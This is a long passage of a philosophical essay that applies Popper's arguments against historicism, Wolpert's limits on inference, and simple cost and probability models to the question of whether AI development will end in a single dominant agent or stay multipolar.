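| 2 | 32 | 16% | 10% | 6% | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 12% | 10% | 6% | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8% | 8% | 6% | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4 |

Over four rounds of mergers, the number of developers fell from 64 to 32, 16, 8 and then 4. The formula N = 64/2ᵗ, where t is the number of rounds, fits these figures perfectly and predicts a single developer after round six. But the mergers stop at four developers, because a treaty has become cheaper than a merger. Nobody could have predicted this from the count alone, because it kept halving until then. Even complete accounts of every merger in the first three rounds would not have helped, because the gain was 10% each time and treaties cost too much for anyone to want one.

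The final world is multipolar if any of the four developers can still leave the treaties. Bostrom would count it as a singleton if the treaties put all four under enforceable rules that cover most of what they do and that none can change or escape alone. Cheap verification could therefore end the mergers and still lead to a singleton through the treaties.

Consolidation could also stop because copying becomes cheaper. Suppose verification stays expensive, so developers keep merging, but once only eight are left, anyone can copy a leading model at little cost. In each round, the eight developers merge into four, and then four newcomers as strong as the merged developers enter, bringing the number back to eight. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, so the number of developers stops falling even though the mergers continue. The result depends on the newcomers being strong. If they can copy the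 model but cannot afford enough computers to run it widely, there may still be eight developers on paper while one of them gains control.

A legitimate forecast of consolidation would state these conditions. For example, it might be that independent developers will keep merging as long as control costs them less than either rivalry or a verified treaty, and few strong newcomers appear. This forecast would be wrong if the mergers stopped while the conditions still held. Someone who had measured the costs this year could also use it to make a short-range unconditional forecast, as the doctor does with scarlet fever.

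Popper thought that social scientists could often state their results as rules about what people cannot do, like the rule that nobody can build a machine that is 100% efficient. One of his examples was that a government cannot raise workers' real income without raising productivity. The corresponding rule here is that nobody can rely on developers to stay independent while merging is their cheapest way to end a costly rivalry. A government that wanted several independent developers would know from this rule that it should make treaties easier to verify, help newcomers, or make mergers more expensive.

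### The case for laws of development

Several philosophers have argued that Popper did not rule out laws of historical development. In *Marx, Popper, and 'historicism'* (1972), W. A. Suchting distinguishes two possible sorts of such law and rejects Popper's arguments against each. He also distinguishes four models of historical determinism when he asks what Marx believed, so on his account a critic of "historicism" may have several views to refute. In "Is any of Popper's arguments against historicism valid?" (1978), Peter Urbach argues that the arguments against developmental laws fail. A. Olding's "A defence of evolutionary laws" followed it in the same issue of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper had shown neither that laws of social development are impossible nor that they are unknowable.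 Hudelson also denied that Marx confused laws with trends in the way Popper suggests.

The argument from uniqueness is open to attack because every event, including every eclipse, is unique if described in enough detail. Scientists get repeated cases by choosing a description that leaves out the differences. History described as "the development of human society" is a single process, but it contains many cases of "two neighbouring states facing a common enemy". To rule out a law of consolidation, Popper would have to show that no useful description makes consolidation one case among many, which does not follow from history happening only once.

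Evolution also provides repeated cases. Birds that settle on islands without predators have lost the ability to fly many times, in separate lineages. A biologist could state this as a law with a direction, that birds tend to become flightless under such conditions, and test it on islands nobody has studied. Popper said that there is "no law of evolution", and that the idea of a law fixing its direction was a nineteenth-century mistake. He needs the narrower claim that no unconditional law fixes the direction of evolution.

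The forecast about the Sun raises another difficulty for Popper, because astronomers could test the physics of each stage separately without watching the Sun complete its life. Someone might similarly test a theory of how firms, states or machines combine and then apply it to an outcome that has never happened before. Even if nobody can test a supposed law on a single case, the law may still be true. The caterpillar example shows at most that people could not discover such a law by looking at one history.

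These objections defeat the claim that developmental laws are impossible. They give much less support to the view that a singleton is inevitable, because the laws they allow for are conditional. Flightless birds evolve where there are no predators, and many flightless species died out after people brought rats and cats to their islands. A law of consolidation would make a singleton inevitable only if its conditions were bound to hold, and neither Kurzweil nor ninjahawk shows that they are.

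### Marcuse's question about competition

Marcuse argued in *Historical Laws* that Popper's arguments against historicism are ultimately political, though he welcomed Popper's openness about the connection. An argument can be valid whatever its author's politics, so this objection does not affect the distinction between laws and trends. Marcuse also complained that Popper treated two very different kinds of theory as one. Writers such as Machiavelli and Spengler expected past patterns to return, while others believed in a development that almost rules out such a return. The claim that AI will end in a singleton is of the second kind, because it predicts something that has never happened.

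The most important objection here concerns the concentration of power. Marcuse pointed out in *Historical Laws* that the state had grown more powerful even in societies that preferred piecemeal reform to grand plans. He asked whether free competition had prevented the concentration of power or promoted it. He also suggested that liberals' faith in gradual reform might have come from an "inexorable" law of their own, the belief that the market harmonizes private interests with the general welfare.

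If Popper was right, his criticism applies to both sides. People who expect AI to remain in many hands because power has always been divided are also extending a trend, and they should say which conditions keep it going. Competition among developers may protect independence by letting newcomers in, or may destroy it by letting the winner buy or ruin the losers. Popper's distinction between trends and laws gives no reason to assume that the world will stay multipolar unless something changes.

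In *Historical Laws*, Marcuse thought that the "alternative to progressive barbarism" might require a change in the whole structure of society, which he called Popper's real bête noire. In the merger example, one cheap technology is enough to stop the consolidation, which may seem to favour Popper, but this result depends on the numbers. If control cost only 1% of joint income and verification never cost less than 4%, treaties would not stop the developers from merging until one was left. A small reform might then achieve nothing, and a government that wanted several independent developers might have to change the terms of competition altogether.

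### How much an explained trend can support

Popper conceded in *The Poverty of Historicism* that "explained trends do exist". He wrote that they last as long as certain conditions do, and that these conditions may themselves be trends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody can base a prediction, conditional or unconditional, on a trend, because a change in conditions may reverse it. This is true of unexplained trends, but a forecaster who knows why developers have been merging, and has good reason to think the causes will last another five years, can reasonably expect the mergers to continue for that long.

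Whether a forecaster can put odds on the result is a separate dispute. Popper held that evidence can never establish a theory as true, or even as "probable" in the sense of the probability calculus. If he was right, a long run of mergers would not make a theory of consolidation any more probable. Most people who give probabilities for AI outcomes reject this view. They think that many successes in varied conditions are some evidence that the causes are robust. They can still accept everything Popper wrote about laws and trends, but his distinction limits how confident they can be, because they have to allow for a change in the conditions at every step.

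That allowance can be large. Suppose the conditions for merging have a 90% chance of surviving each round, independently of earlier rounds. Going from 64 developers to one takes six rounds, and the chance that the conditions survive all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With four developers left, only two rounds remain and the chance is 81%. The forecaster has to get the 90% from studying what drives the costs of rivalry, control and verification, and how easily newcomers can enter, not from counting mergers.

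Defenders of consolidation can often explain one trend by another. For instance, better AI might make a large organization cheaper to control every year by monitoring its staff and machines. But the same monitoring could help rivals check that each is keeping a treaty, which would make merging less attractive. In this example, mergers continue only if controlling an organization still costs less than verifying a treaty. Which cost falls faster will depend partly on inventions that nobody has made yet.

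## Whether the growth of knowledge can be predicted

Popper thought that nobody could foresee inventions, and that this alone refuted historicism. He set out the argument in five steps in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. This argument applies to AI more directly than his others because AI developers compete largely by making discoveries.

### The five steps

In paraphrase, the argument runs as follows.

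1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can use rational or scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no historical counterpart of theoretical physics, meaning a scientific theory of history that people could use to make such predictions.
5. Therefore historicists are trying to do something impossible, and historicism collapses.

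The premise about influence is easy to accept. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, illustrates it with antibiotics, and uses the economist Thomas Malthus to show how the two premises work together. Malthus expected population to outrun the food supply until mass starvation became inevitable. He could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births. New knowledge ruined this forecast, but others might have survived. Someone who told Malthus that farmers would find ways to grow far more food would have been right, even without knowing the chemistry of fertilizer.

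The third step claims too much as it stands. If knowledge influences only some of what happens, people may still be able to predict the rest. Popper acknowledges in the preface, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes at length, that the argument rules out predicting developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. So anyone who uses the argument against a particular forecast has to show that the outcome depends on things people have yet to learn.

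The fourth step also excludes less than it seems to. Peter Turchin and others build mathematical models of how societies change and test them against historical data, an approach they call cliodynamics. The same post suggests that Popper's argument does not rule out this work, because Turchin uses predictions to find out which models are right, not to make unconditional forecasts. Evolutionary biologists likewise have a good theory of how species change, but cannot predict which species will exist in ten million years.

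### Content, date and amount

Most of the dispute is about whether people can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper argued that they cannot, because if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains that if someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and not a future discovery. Popper found the argument convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof.

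"Predicting the growth of knowledge" could mean predicting what people will discover, when they will discover it, or how much more they will be able to do as a result. Popper's argument applies only to the first. Suppose a machine looks for a factor of 8,633 by trying the prime numbers in order, one per second. If the number has a factor, it must have a prime factor below its square root, which is about 93, and there are 24 primes below 93. The machine's designer therefore knows in advance that within 24 seconds the machine will either find a factor or establish that there is none. The designer can also work out how much longer a bigger number would take. But the designer can't know in advance that the machine will find 89 without already knowing that 89 is a factor.

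The claim that people cannot predict the content of future knowledge is close to a logical truth, but they can sometimes predict some of it. They can guess correctly. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make one. They can also work out part of a discovery from a theory they already have. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used his periodic table to describe an unknown element similar to aluminium, with an atomic weight of about 68. Chemists found gallium four years later, and its atomic weight is about 70. But Mendeleev could not have described quantum mechanics, which later explained why his table worked.

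Mises Wire objects more directly that Popper's premise is true only because of how he defines future knowledge. It gives the example of a professor who tells a class that they will not know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they do not know the answer to. This is true of any such question, but it does not show that the exam contains one. Popper's definition likewise does not show that people in the future will know anything that we do not know now.

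This is a good objection to Popper's claim that he had refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons", but it matters less for the use he wanted to make of the argument. Mises Wire agrees that people have constantly made unexpected discoveries and will probably continue to. Anyone who claims to be certain of an outcome has to rule out every discovery that could prevent it, so a good reason to expect surprises is enough to undermine that certainty.

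Logic hardly limits people's ability to predict when they will learn something. Doctors running a trial often know to within a few weeks when they will find out whether a drug works, although they don't know what the answer will be. Logic doesn't prevent people from predicting how much a technology will improve either. Chipmakers planned around Moore's law for decades without knowing which inventions would keep it going. Whether people can forecast AI capabilities equally well has to be judged from their record, and Popper's argument gives no reason to think that they can't.

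Popper argued that we cannot predict today what we will discover tomorrow. This does not refute Kurzweil's forecasts, because they are mostly about amounts, but it does apply to forecasts of who will be in control if control depends on which discoveries people make as well as how many.

### A machine that tries to predict itself

Even the claim about content can be disputed, because a discovery is an event in somebody's brain, and brains obey the laws of physics. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace argued that an intelligence that knew all those laws, and the exact present state of the universe, could calculate the whole future. Such an intelligence could calculate a discovery before anyone made it. Popper held that scientists reach new theories by a leap of the imagination, and he approvingly quoted Einstein's remark that there is "no logical path" to the most universal laws (Stanford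 Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Laplace's intelligence could still calculate that leap from the state of the scientist's brain.

Popper wanted a proof that would hold even in a deterministic universe like Laplace's. He read a paper on the subject to the British Society for the History of Science on 15 November 1948, according to the catalogue of his papers in the Online Archive of California, three months after his Amsterdam talk about eclipses and revolutions. He published an expanded version in 1950 as "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics". Izolda Takacs, who has written on the same paradox, traces his reasoning to Kurt Gödel, the logician who proved that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. The fullest version of the argument is in *The Open Universe*, which Popper had largely finished by 1962 but did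 not publish until 1982.

Popper's *The Open Universe* contains several arguments against Laplace. The biologist John Maynard Smith describes one of them in his review for the London Review of Books. Nobody can measure the present with perfect precision, and Popper used a result by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard to argue that nobody can work out how much precision would be enough, since a vanishingly small difference now can produce an enormous difference later. Maynard Smith had rejected Laplace's argument for a simpler reason, that no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the information.

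Popper claimed that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results. His proof does not depend on measurement. A prediction is useful only if the predictor finishes it before the event, but the predictor's own state while it is calculating is part of what it has to predict.

Suppose a machine that takes one step per second must predict what its display will show after ten seconds. It has a complete description of itself, so it simulates its own steps one by one. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, so the simulation takes at least ten seconds. Displaying the answer takes at least one more step, so the prediction arrives at least a second late. A faster machine would also be late, because it would have more steps to simulate (ten thousand, if it takes a thousand per second).

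This works only if the machine has no shortcut. A machine built to display 7 forever can immediately and correctly predict that it will be displaying 7 in ten seconds. People do something similar when they predict that they will have lunch at one o'clock and then make sure that they do. So a predictor can sometimes predict things about itself.

No shortcut can remove the second difficulty. Suppose an engineer connects the machine to a lamp that will be off at noon if the machine displays "on" at eleven, and on if it displays "off". If somebody asks the machine to display at eleven whether the lamp will be on at noon, whatever it displays will be wrong, even if it has a perfect description of itself, the lamp and the wiring, and unlimited time to compute.

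### Wolpert's theorems

The lamp is a simple case of a result that David Wolpert, then a scientist at NASA, proved for predictors in general. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert wrote that people trained in computer science would recognize some statements in Popper's proof as "formally meaningless". Wolpert's proof avoids Popper's assumptions about how long predictions take.

Let U be the set of all histories that the laws of physics allow the universe to have, and let u be one of them. Wolpert defines a device as a pair of functions on U. The value X(u) describes how the device is set up in history u, including the question somebody has asked it. The value Y(u) is its answer, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The device infers some quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setting x such that

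whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) = +1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 if not.

People can set the device up to answer any question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?", and its answer is then guaranteed to be right.

No device can infer its own answer. It would have to answer the question "Is your answer no?" correctly, which means answering yes exactly when it answers no. That requires Y(u) = −Y(u), which is impossible because the device's answer, Y(u), is either +1 or −1. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) describes the results about such devices as extensions of the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans were liars.

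Wolpert gives an example in which the whole universe replaces the lamp. A computer in a clockwork universe displays either yes or no at a certain moment. The laws of physics determine what each possible state of the universe in which it displays yes will become a day later, and H is the set of those later states. The computer is asked to display, at that first moment, whether the universe will be outside H a day later. If it displays yes, the universe will be inside H, and if it displays no, the universe will be outside. It is wrong either way, even if its programmers have given it the correct answer.

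These results hold under any laws of physics, even for computers more powerful than any that engineers could build. But they only rule out a guarantee of being right on every question, so they are less useful against historicism than they first appear. Wolpert's definition does not mention time, so his results apply to memory as well as prediction, and no recording device can be infallible about everything in the past. Historians can still write history despite this limit, so the theorem alone does not show that forecasting is hopeless.

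Wolpert also notes that such limits often do not matter in practice, because people usually care about particular quantities, and for any particular quantity there is a device that infers it. That device might exist only as a pair of functions that nobody can build. But his theorems do not imply that every possible predictor must answer "Will AI end in a singleton?" incorrectly.

### Predictors outside the system

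Anyone who looks at the machine's display at eleven o'clock can say with certainty whether the lamp will be on at noon. The onlooker can do this without a better computer than the machine, because the lamp isn't connected to the onlooker's answer. An outsider can therefore predict what an insider cannot, so Popper's result seems to apply only to insiders.

Popper could reply that everyone who forecasts human history is part of it. In the 1957 preface he extended his proof from single predictors to societies of interacting predictors, and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. An alien astronomer might foresee our discoveries, but that would not help a government on Earth unless the alien told it. The government could then act on the message, which would make the alien part of the history it was predicting.

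However, extending the argument to societies proves less than Popper wanted. It shows at most that a society cannot predict all its future results. One member might still predict a great deal about the others, as the onlooker does with the machine. For example, physics teachers belong to the same society as their pupils, yet they can often predict what the pupils will find in an experiment, because the discovery is new only to the pupils. Popper's original point, that whoever knows the content of a discovery has already made it, still applies to discoveries that are new to everybody.

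Takacs draws a stronger conclusion, that an omniscient predictor could not exist "even in a Platonic sense". This seems right if the predictor belongs to the world it predicts, since a predictor that knew everything would have to know its own answers. But forecasting a singleton does not require omniscience, only being right about whether AI will end in a single agent.

### Discoveries that make no difference

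The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre defended the claim about content with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within the next ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first person describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel in the future, because they have just invented it by describing it.

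MacIntyre's story works because the wheel was a radically new idea. A Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without inventing anything, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Many discoveries that might affect AI are like this. People can already describe cheap mass surveillance or an unbreakable cipher, but they don't know whether anyone can make them work. MacIntyre's argument therefore allows forecasters to list possibilities and put odds on them, though they should expect the list to omit some that matter.

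Even a full description of the wheel would not have told anyone how people would use it. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on toys but not on carts. This supports Popper's argument, because a historical forecaster has to predict both an invention and its effect on history.

Alexander Rosenberg's 1993 paper "Scientific Innovation and the Limits of Social Prediction" is part of the same debate, and "limits" suits the evidence better than Popper's "impossible", because new knowledge upsets some social forecasts more than others. An unknown discovery is unlikely to upset an insurer's forecast of next year's deaths from heart disease, since doctors would take longer than a year to adopt a new treatment, but it could easily upset a forecast for 2100.

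Some forecasts may also be safe over long periods. Urbach rejected all of Popper's arguments against historicism. The most promising way to reject this one is to accept that nobody can predict new knowledge but deny that such knowledge affects the outcome. Mises Wire makes a similar point about Marxism. Even if Popper is right that nobody can know every important future development, Marxists could still know one of them, that capitalism is doomed.

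Critics of historicism reply that knowing an outcome in advance requires a reason to think that no discovery will change it. Physicists have such a reason to be confident that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine, because the conservation of energy applies to every machine, including those nobody has thought of. Marxists have not given a comparable reason why nothing people learn about managing an economy could save capitalism.

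McDonough finds a different gap in the argument. Popper's premise about influence refers to human knowledge in general, but his premise about prediction refers only to scientific knowledge. McDonough uses this to defend Oswald Spengler, who wrote *The Decline of the West* and believed that every culture has a destiny that people can feel but cannot prove. On this view, science changes only the surface of history. In one of McDonough's examples, a clever boy called Johnny understands that his thefts will land him in prison and sincerely promises to reform. His uncle, a policeman for 35 years, doubts it, and Johnny robs a church collection box that same night.

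The example illustrates that people often ignore what they know. It could apply to AI developers, who might understand the dangers of racing one another and race anyway. But McDonough's policeman can predict without any sense of destiny because he has seen many boys like Johnny, and nobody has watched other civilizations develop AI. McDonough says he need not show that intuitive knowledge of destiny exists, only that Popper has given no argument against it. That is enough to find a gap in Popper's logic, but it gives no reason to believe a particular prophecy.

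Eerik Lagerspetz's "Predictability and the Growth of Knowledge" (2004) defends Popper's argument against some of its critics but concludes that the argument rests on a weak form of historicism. This may be because Popper can say something about the future only if knowledge keeps growing and influencing events. That is a trend, and Popper insisted that trends last only as long as their conditions do. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he identified some of these conditions when he explained how someone could stop scientific progress by closing or controlling laboratories and suppressing scientific journals.

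To deny that an outcome is certain, Popper needs only a real chance that knowledge will keep growing, so for most purposes the possibility of stopping that growth does little to weaken his argument. It matters for AI because a singleton might be able to stop it. If a singleton controlled all research, it could prevent the discoveries that would otherwise make its future hard to predict. Popper's argument therefore applies much better to whether a singleton will form than to what would happen under one that had already stopped other people from making discoveries.

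### What consolidation depends on

Popper's argument applies to consolidation only if new knowledge could affect it. It clearly could, in at least four areas.

| Area | What might favour consolidation | What might favour independence |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | One authority can cheaply watch every laboratory and data centre | Small groups can hide large computations |
| Cryptography | Somebody finds a fast way to break the ciphers that everyone uses | Rivals can prove that they are keeping a treaty without revealing their secrets |
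| Attack and defence | The leader can disable its rivals' machines before they can respond | Defenders can repair weaknesses faster than attackers can find them |
| Copying of models | Owners can prevent others from stealing or imitating their models | Anyone can reproduce a leading model at low cost |

Even the direction of some of these effects is uncertain. If small groups can hide large computations, a would-be ruler will have trouble controlling them. But rivals will also have trouble checking that everyone is keeping a treaty, and in the merger example from the previous section, developers merged because verification was expensive.

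A forecaster who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2040 still could not predict from that alone who would gain the advantage. Better AI would find more weaknesses in software and also repair more of them. It would help governments watch people and also help people hide. The outcome depends on which task in each pair turns out to be easier, and that depends more on what is discovered than on the overall amount of progress.

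Defenders of the argument from a decisive lead can object that a developer far enough ahead of everyone else would find some way to win, whatever the facts about ciphers or surveillance turned out to be. This is a serious objection, because people often predict who will win without predicting how. Somebody who watches a grandmaster play a beginner at chess, for example, can be almost certain of the result without knowing what moves either player will make.

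But chess has rules that are the same for both players and known in advance, and spectators have seen grandmasters beat many beginners. AI developers do not yet know all the rules, and some of them might protect the weaker side completely. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that no amount of computing power can break a one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message, if its users keep the key secret and never reuse it. A much stronger opponent could still steal the key or threaten the person who holds it. The argument from a decisive lead may well be right that a big enough advantage usually wins, but it can't show that no discovery would ever let a weaker developer hold out.

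### Whether a more capable AI could make the prediction

A much more capable AI might be able to foresee these discoveries even if people cannot. It might already know things that human scientists were about to discover, and it could then predict those discoveries as the teacher predicts the class's results. To that extent, whether the growth of knowledge can be predicted depends on who is predicting it.

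An AI would not escape the proof, however. Wolpert's result applies to any device, and greater speed would not help a device predict itself. If an AI made most of the world's discoveries, most of the hard predictions would be about its own discoveries, and it could not say today what it would discover next year without having already made the discovery. As it took over research from people, it would get better at predicting what they would find, but those predictions would matter less.

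An AI would also have to run experiments. Suppose the behavior of some new material determines whether defenders can hold out against attackers. The AI might choose the right experiment and interpret it far faster than any human team, but it would still have to wait for the result unless the answer could be derived from existing theory.

Prediction would be harder for an AI that had rivals of the same kind. Wolpert proved that two devices cannot both infer each other if they are "distinguishable", meaning that any setting of one is compatible with any setting of the other. Suppose each device can infer the other. Then somebody can set up device A so that its answer always matches B's, which makes A = B. Somebody else can set up B so that its answer is always the opposite of A's, which makes B = −A. Since the settings are compatible, both can happen at once, and then A = −A, which is impossible.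 If two developers each build an AI to predict the other's, and neither controls how the other sets up its machine, at least one developer will have no guarantee of a correct prediction.

Wolpert's theorem leaves open the possibility that one of two AIs might predict the other without being predictable in return, which could be a large advantage in a conflict. Wolpert also proves that no two devices can "strongly" infer each other, where strong inference means that one device can emulate the other for any setting. A universe can therefore contain at most one device that can emulate all the rest.

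The theorem doesn't prove that AI must end in a singleton. "At most one" allows for none, and the theorem is about what a device can infer, whereas a singleton needs to be able to control things. The onlooker, for example, can predict the lamp perfectly but can't switch it on.

Wolpert's theorems concern guaranteed answers, so a capable AI might still study the four areas in the table and estimate the likelihood of each discovery much more accurately than any human forecaster. Popper's argument does not rule this out either. If such an AI put the probability of a singleton at 80%, people would have reason to take the forecast seriously, particularly if it had done well on earlier questions. But they would also have reason to question a forecast of certainty, because the AI would need to have ruled out discoveries it had not yet made.

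### Certainty that AI will stay multipolar

The argument counts equally against people who are certain that AI will end in a singleton and people who are certain that it will not. New knowledge could stop ciphers from protecting the weak or stop secrets from leaking, so neither is grounds for certainty that a singleton won't form.

The merger example can show how little new knowledge it takes to change a forecast. As before, R, V and K are the costs of rivalry, verification and control, and developers merge when R and V are both greater than K. The table starts from the same invented figures and adds one discovery at a time.

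| Latest discovery | R | V | K | What developers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 6% | Merge |
| Treaties become cheap to verify | 10% | 4% | 6% | Stay separate |
| Large organizations become cheap to control | 10% | 4% | 1% | Merge |
| Rivalry becomes almost harmless | 0.5% | 4% | 1% | Stay separate |

Each discovery reverses the result. A forecaster who knew only the first row could soundly explain why developers merge, and one who knew the first two rows could explain equally well why they stop. Both would be right about the conditions of their own time, but they would have no basis for predicting the final outcome unless they could also rule out further discoveries that would change the costs enough to matter.

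A government has no reason to spend money on keeping power divided if it thinks a singleton is inevitable, or if it is certain that AI will stay in many hands anyway. In the second case, it might allow a merger or ignore a developer's growing lead because it assumes competitors will always catch up. If a discovery then made catching up impossible, the government might learn this too late to act.

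The argument applies equally to certainty about either outcome, but it does not make the two outcomes equally likely. The discoveries people could make might mostly favour one outcome, and some of their effects might be harder to undo than others. The table assumes that developers can separate again whenever the costs change. If mergers were permanent, the favourable costs in the first row would lead permanently to a single developer, provided they lasted until only one was left. A later discovery that lowered the cost of treaties would not change this, because there would be no other developer to sign one with.

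## Models of permanent outcomes and of forecasts that change events

If mergers are permanent, someone could accept nearly everything Popper wrote about the growth of knowledge and still reply to him. The reply would be that even if nobody can predict the path AI will take, people can predict that it will end in a single agent, because that is the one state that can't be left once it is reached.

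### An endpoint without a path

Suppose a gambler keeps betting £1 on the toss of a fair coin against a casino with unlimited money. The gambler will eventually go broke with probability 1, although nobody can predict any of the tosses or how rich the gambler will get before then. Ruin is permanent because someone with no money cannot bet, and in a fair game the gambler's fortune has no average tendency to grow.

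Mathematicians call ruin an absorbing state, meaning a state with a way in and no way out. A singleton would be absorbing if it could defeat every threat forever. Suppose that a singleton has a 5% chance of forming in each period during which the world is multipolar. (This number is invented, like the others in these models, and a period could be a year or a decade.) The chance that one has formed after n periods is

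P(n) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

After 50 periods this is about 92%, and after 100 it is more than 99%. It tends to 1 as n grows.

The chance doesn't have to be constant. Discoveries could change it unpredictably, and a singleton would still be certain in the long run as long as the chance never fell below some fixed minimum above zero. With a minimum of 1% per period, the probability of a singleton after 300 periods would be at least 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Popper's five steps therefore do not refute the argument. Its supporters can agree that nobody can foresee what people will learn, because they need to claim only that people will never learn anything that rules out a singleton for good. On this argument, Vinge could reasonably be surer of the outcome than of the process.

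### What the calculation assumes

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Chance that a singleton forms in each period | Probability of a singleton at period 50 | Probability in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 92% | 100% |
| 5%, falling by a fifth each period | 22% | 22% |
| 5% divided by the number of the period | 20% | 100% |
| 5%, with a 2% chance of a permanent plural settlement | 70% | 71% |
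| Equally likely to be always 5% or always zero | 46% | 50% |
| 5%, but an existing singleton has a 1% chance of breaking up | 80% | 83% |

If the chance falls by a fifth each period, perhaps because developers get better at protecting their independence, it goes from 5% to 4%, then 3.2%, and these chances add up to 0.05/(1 − 0.8), or 25%. The probability that a singleton ever forms is slightly lower, about 22%, because each period's chance applies only if no singleton has formed already. The world will then probably stay multipolar forever, even though a singleton is possible in every period. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £10 and wins 55% of the bets has only a 13% chance of ever going broke, because going broke becomes less likely as the winnings grow.

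When no other permanent outcome is possible, a singleton is certain in the long run only if the chances of one forming in each period add up to infinity. Even then, it may take too long to matter. If the chance is 5% in the first period, 2.5% in the second, 1.67% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, but the probability of a singleton takes about 10²² periods to reach 92%. If the periods are years, that is hundreds of billions of times the present age of the universe.

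Consolidation may also have a permanent rival. Suppose several powers could bind themselves so firmly that none could ever take over, and that this has a 2% chance of happening in each period. Each period then has a 93% chance of settling nothing, and the probability that consolidation comes first is

0.05 + 0.93 × 0.05 + 0.93² × 0.05 + … = 0.05/0.07 = 5/7.

The probability of a singleton never rises above 5/7, however long the wait. A government that wanted a plural world could double the chance of a settlement to 4%, which would cut the probability of a singleton to 5/9, or 56%. Slowing everything down so that the chances of a singleton and a settlement both halved would delay the outcome without changing the odds.

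The forecaster may also be wrong about the model. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a singleton forming is equally likely to be 5% per period or zero. After 50 periods without a singleton, the forecaster should think there is only about a 7% probability that the 5% figure is right. Each further period without one should make a singleton seem less likely, whereas someone certain of the 5% figure would keep believing that one was bound to form eventually.

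Anyone who applies this argument to AI needs evidence that the chance of consolidation will not fade away, that no plural arrangement can become permanent first, and that nobody can undo a singleton. Without that evidence, the argument gives only a conditional forecast, and its conditions are very demanding.

### Whether a singleton could last forever

Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges from emerging. Evidence that an agency is a singleton would not be enough to show that it will remain one. By his definition a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, but an agency could meet that definition in one century and stop meeting it in the next, for instance because somebody found a new way to hide from surveillance.

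The arithmetic that makes a singleton certain to form would also make it certain to end. If a singleton has a constant 1% chance of breaking up in each period, it lasts 100 periods on average. If a new one then has a 5% chance of forming in each period, the world alternates between one agent and many, with a singleton in place five sixths of the time. For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 periods, a singleton's chance of breaking up would have to be below about one in 9,500 per period. To have any chance of lasting forever, its risk of breaking up would have to be zero or fall quickly enough that the risks over all periods add up to a finite number. Nobody has observed a singleton, so there is no measured break-up rate to use in these calculations.

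The risk could fall because a machine singleton would not grow old or need an heir, could repair each weakness it found, and could control research that might otherwise produce new threats. But it could also fail without a challenger, through an accident or its own mistake. It would have no neighbours to learn from when things went wrong, though Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this danger. Those societies would also be the most likely source of internal challenges, so keeping them would help protect the singleton against its own errors but expose it to some risk of rebellion.

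Bostrom is therefore justified in saying "might", but that is not enough to show that a singleton is the endpoint of history. Permanence matters less to a government deciding what to do now, because a singleton that lasted ten thousand years would be worth planning for, whether it was good or bad.

A plural settlement has to pass the same test. If it could break down and a singleton could not, a singleton would eventually win, though possibly after a very long period of divided power. If both could break down, the time the world spent under each would depend on how long it lasted as much as on how often it formed. For example, if singletons formed two and a half times as often as settlements but had a 0.5% chance of ending in each period, compared with 0.1% for settlements, the world would still spend about twice as much time under settlements.

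### Forecasts that change what they predict

All these chances depend on what people do, and people act partly on what they expect. Suppose governments read that a singleton is inevitable and give up on treaties, so that the chance of a plural settlement falls from 2% per period to 0.5%. The long-run probability of a singleton then rises from 71% to 91%. The forecast would be reflexive, meaning that its publication changes the chance that it comes true.

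Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek legend, Oedipus's father heard a prophecy that his son would kill him, and the steps he took to prevent it led to the killing. Popper's example in *The Poverty of Historicism* was a prediction that share prices would rise for three days and then fall. Everyone would sell on the third day, so prices would fall early and the prediction would be wrong.

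A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. The sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it will. Merton warned that the prophet would cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along.

Two papers published in 1954 showed that social scientists can in principle make a correct public prediction even if it affects the outcome, which some people had concluded was impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election polls that might influence the election.

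Let p be the published probability of some event, and let R(p) be its actual probability once people have reacted to the forecast. The forecast is consistent if

R(p) = p.

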